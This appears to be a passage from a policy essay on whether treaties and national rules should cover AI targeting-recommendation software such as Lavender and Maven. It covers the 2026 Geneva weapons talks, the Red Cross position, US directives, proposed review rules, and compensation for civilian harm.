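Opponents reply that a person who can refuse is a safeguard. A strike crew may see children outside a house and turn back, but nobody has that chance with a weapon that attacks without supervision. This is a good reason to treat decision-support systems differently from autonomous weapons when someone looks again before the strike. The officer who has 3.6 seconds to review each name could also refuse, but has seen nothing that would be a reason to do so.

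A wider category could also include maps, databases and spreadsheets. *Stop Saying "AI" (2026)* reports that Israel has played down Lavender by comparing it to a glorified Excel sheet. Much of Maven's work is data handling. Special reviews for all of it would burden armies without protecting anyone, and might delay maps that show where hospitals are.

Defining the category by function would avoid most of this problem. Rules could cover any software that scores, ranks or proposes particular people or objects for attack. That definition would exclude the hospital map but include a spreadsheet that sorted men by suspicion. The spreadsheet should be included because the men face the same danger whether a neural network or a simple formula produced the score. The definition would probably also include Ukraine's Avengers when it marks a tank, so the rules would need lighter requirements for military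 equipment that an operator can see on camera.

### The talks in Geneva

The most practical objection is that including decision-support systems could prevent a treaty on autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement.

Even the narrower subject of autonomous weapons has caused long disputes over scope. In September 2025 delegations argued about whether such a weapon must be able to "identify" targets as well as select and engage them. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, explains that some took "identify" to mean recognizing something that matches a target profile, and others took it to mean developing the profile. The second reading could leave a large gap. A drone that hunted people from a list made by separate software might not count as an autonomous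 weapon, and the software wouldn't count either, because it can't fire.

The experts' group finished its work in September 2026. Before it adopted its report, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated his understanding of the definition for the record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that military personnel have determined themselves and a category of targets within which the system chooses. Only a system that chooses within a category is clearly autonomous.

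If the 1,000 names went to drones that can select and attack people on their own, a government could argue that personnel had determined the group, since an officer approved every name. But the software picked the men, and the officer could not explain why any of them was on the list. The example In den Bosch gave was a particular formation that personnel had identified, which suggests he meant more than approving a list. If the aircraft are piloted, as in the original case, the list falls outside the definition whether or not approval counts as determining the group.

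AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had accepted the text. Later that month, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. That requirement was the provision closest to a rule on recommended targets. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, described the same report and said the two countries had also removed requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably.

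Delegations had also disagreed on the standard of human control. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March the United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". An officer who honestly believed in the software could meet the American standard after spending 3.6 seconds on each name. "Control" is more demanding, but it does not specify how much time and evidence the officer needs. Turkey accepted the final text on the understanding that its references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard.

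The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Midway through, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority then made successive concessions. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 became one to negotiate an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on November 21, the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status.

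Governments that could not agree to negotiate about autonomous weapons would hardly have agreed to negotiate about decision-support systems such as Maven as well. But leaving those systems out did not win over Russia or the United States, so a narrow scope does not guarantee a treaty. Løvold, who favors binding rules, thinks supporters of such rules must now seek them outside the convention. A forum without a veto could cover both subjects, though the countries that use decision-support software most might stay away.

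The UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, has handled autonomous weapons and decision-support systems separately. It adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in December 2023. A year later, it asked the secretary-general to collect views on other military uses of AI, including decision support. This separation keeps disputes over targeting software from delaying the weapons talks, but it has so far produced only discussion and no limits.

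### The Red Cross committee's position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons and a broader principle of human control. Since 2021 it has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. In August it published a working paper on what a binding agreement on these weapons should contain (ICRC, 2026). In a November speech to the Security Council, the committee's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, applied the principle of human control to any "weapon, technology or method of war" (ICRC, 2026). Targeting software is a technology of war even if it isn't a weapon, so the principle would cover it.

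The committee has also recommended that decision-support software assist, but not replace, the people who make legal judgments. Under that principle, the officer would have to make a judgment about each man, which is impossible in 3.6 seconds. Extending the proposed ban on weapons that target people to cover this software would go much further. It would forbid the list itself, however carefully analysts checked it, along with careful uses such as sorting leads on a few dozen known commanders.

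### The gap in American policy

The US directive on autonomous weapons has a similar gap. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it applies only to weapon systems. Senior officials would normally have to review an autonomous drone meant to hunt the 1,000 men before the Pentagon developed it, but the directive requires no such review of software that lists the men for a pilot to bomb. Other rules on targeting and the law of war would still apply to the software.

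谭 reports that the directive update ordered in June had not appeared by late September. Several provisions of the existing directive resemble those the United States helped delete in Geneva, so the update may loosen the rules for autonomous weapons before anyone writes rules for target recommendations.

Since Minab, the case for action by Congress has been that it could regulate American forces without Russia's consent. Congress could, for example, fund Maven only if the Pentagon reported how many recommendations staff refused and how many later proved wrong. Such a law would apply only to the United States, but its system is one of the most widely used.

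### Rules on use

Separate rules for decision support could specify what staff must do before they act on a recommendation. This table applies five possible rules to the 1,000 names:

| Rule | Effect on the list | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 minutes of review for each name | One officer needs 333 hours, or 334 officers need an hour | An officer can leave a file open without reading it |
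| Testing at the threshold in use, with at most 5 percent of marks wrong | The list fails, because 10 percent are wrong | A loose definition of "militant" can hide errors |
| A record of the time spent, evidence opened and names refused | The approval goes ahead, but investigators can see how quick it was | The army may keep the record secret |
| Independent evidence against each person | Officers must drop every name that has only a score | They may accept weak evidence, such as a male voice on the phone |
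| No scoring of whole populations | The army can't make the list this way | It may call most of the population suspects |

A minimum review time is the easiest rule to understand but the crudest. A rocket crew may leave within 15 minutes, so the rule would need an exception for immediate threats. The men in the example are at home, and most of the strikes on them could wait. The rule should also count the time officers spend on each name, because if 100 officers share the list and review it for an hour, each man gets six minutes.

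Independent evidence would probably prevent more mistakes than a longer review of the same phone records. Suppose the software lists 900 militants and 100 other men. A second source that was right about 90 percent of the people in each group, with errors independent of the software's, would confirm 810 of the militants and only ten of the other men. Twenty more minutes with the phone records might leave most of those 100 men on the list.

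### Existing law and the Pentagon's process

Some governments think existing law is enough. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on autonomous weapons and that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The case for relying on existing law is more persuasive when its supporters specify what that law already forbids.

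In *Automating civilian harm*, a June 2026 paper on Lavender, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak conclude that using the system leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. Their conclusion doesn't depend on classing Lavender as an autonomous weapon, since Woodcock describes it in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about the paper, as an early stage of the kill chain and not as a system that attacks. Their case relies on published accounts in which everyone above a threshold becomes a target. It would be much weaker if analysts independently verified each person, as the Israeli military maintains they do.

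The duty to take precautions applies to the hour the officer has to verify targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military can't excuse a failure to do so by pointing to time pressure it created deliberately. An army that could have assigned 100 officers or waited a week would therefore have a poor defense. The law also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it has no rule on whether a known error rate of 10 percent creates doubt about every name. The main advantage of adding to the existing law is that a specific rule could settle this.

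In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that Minab resulted from a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not AI took part. She notes that the Pentagon's abandoned civilian-harm program had employed about 166 people. She also cites research on more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of the civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. Better procedures could reduce such errors whatever software the military uses.

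The software still matters under her argument. She warns that AI can spread bad data faster and that putting a human in the loop is not a solution by itself. She wrote in April, five months before officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven. A good process would need rules for using the software, so her proposal is compatible with the five rules above.

Crootof also identifies a gap that none of those rules would close. A person is criminally liable for a war crime only if they act willfully, and a state is responsible only if it commits an internationally wrongful act. Neither international nor domestic law guarantees compensation for families after an accident. She proposes compensating them without requiring a war crimes conviction. If an army had to pay for each of the 100 wrongly listed men it killed, it would have a financial reason to identify them before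 approving the list. Their families would still need to show that the men were civilians, and the army would hold most of the evidence.
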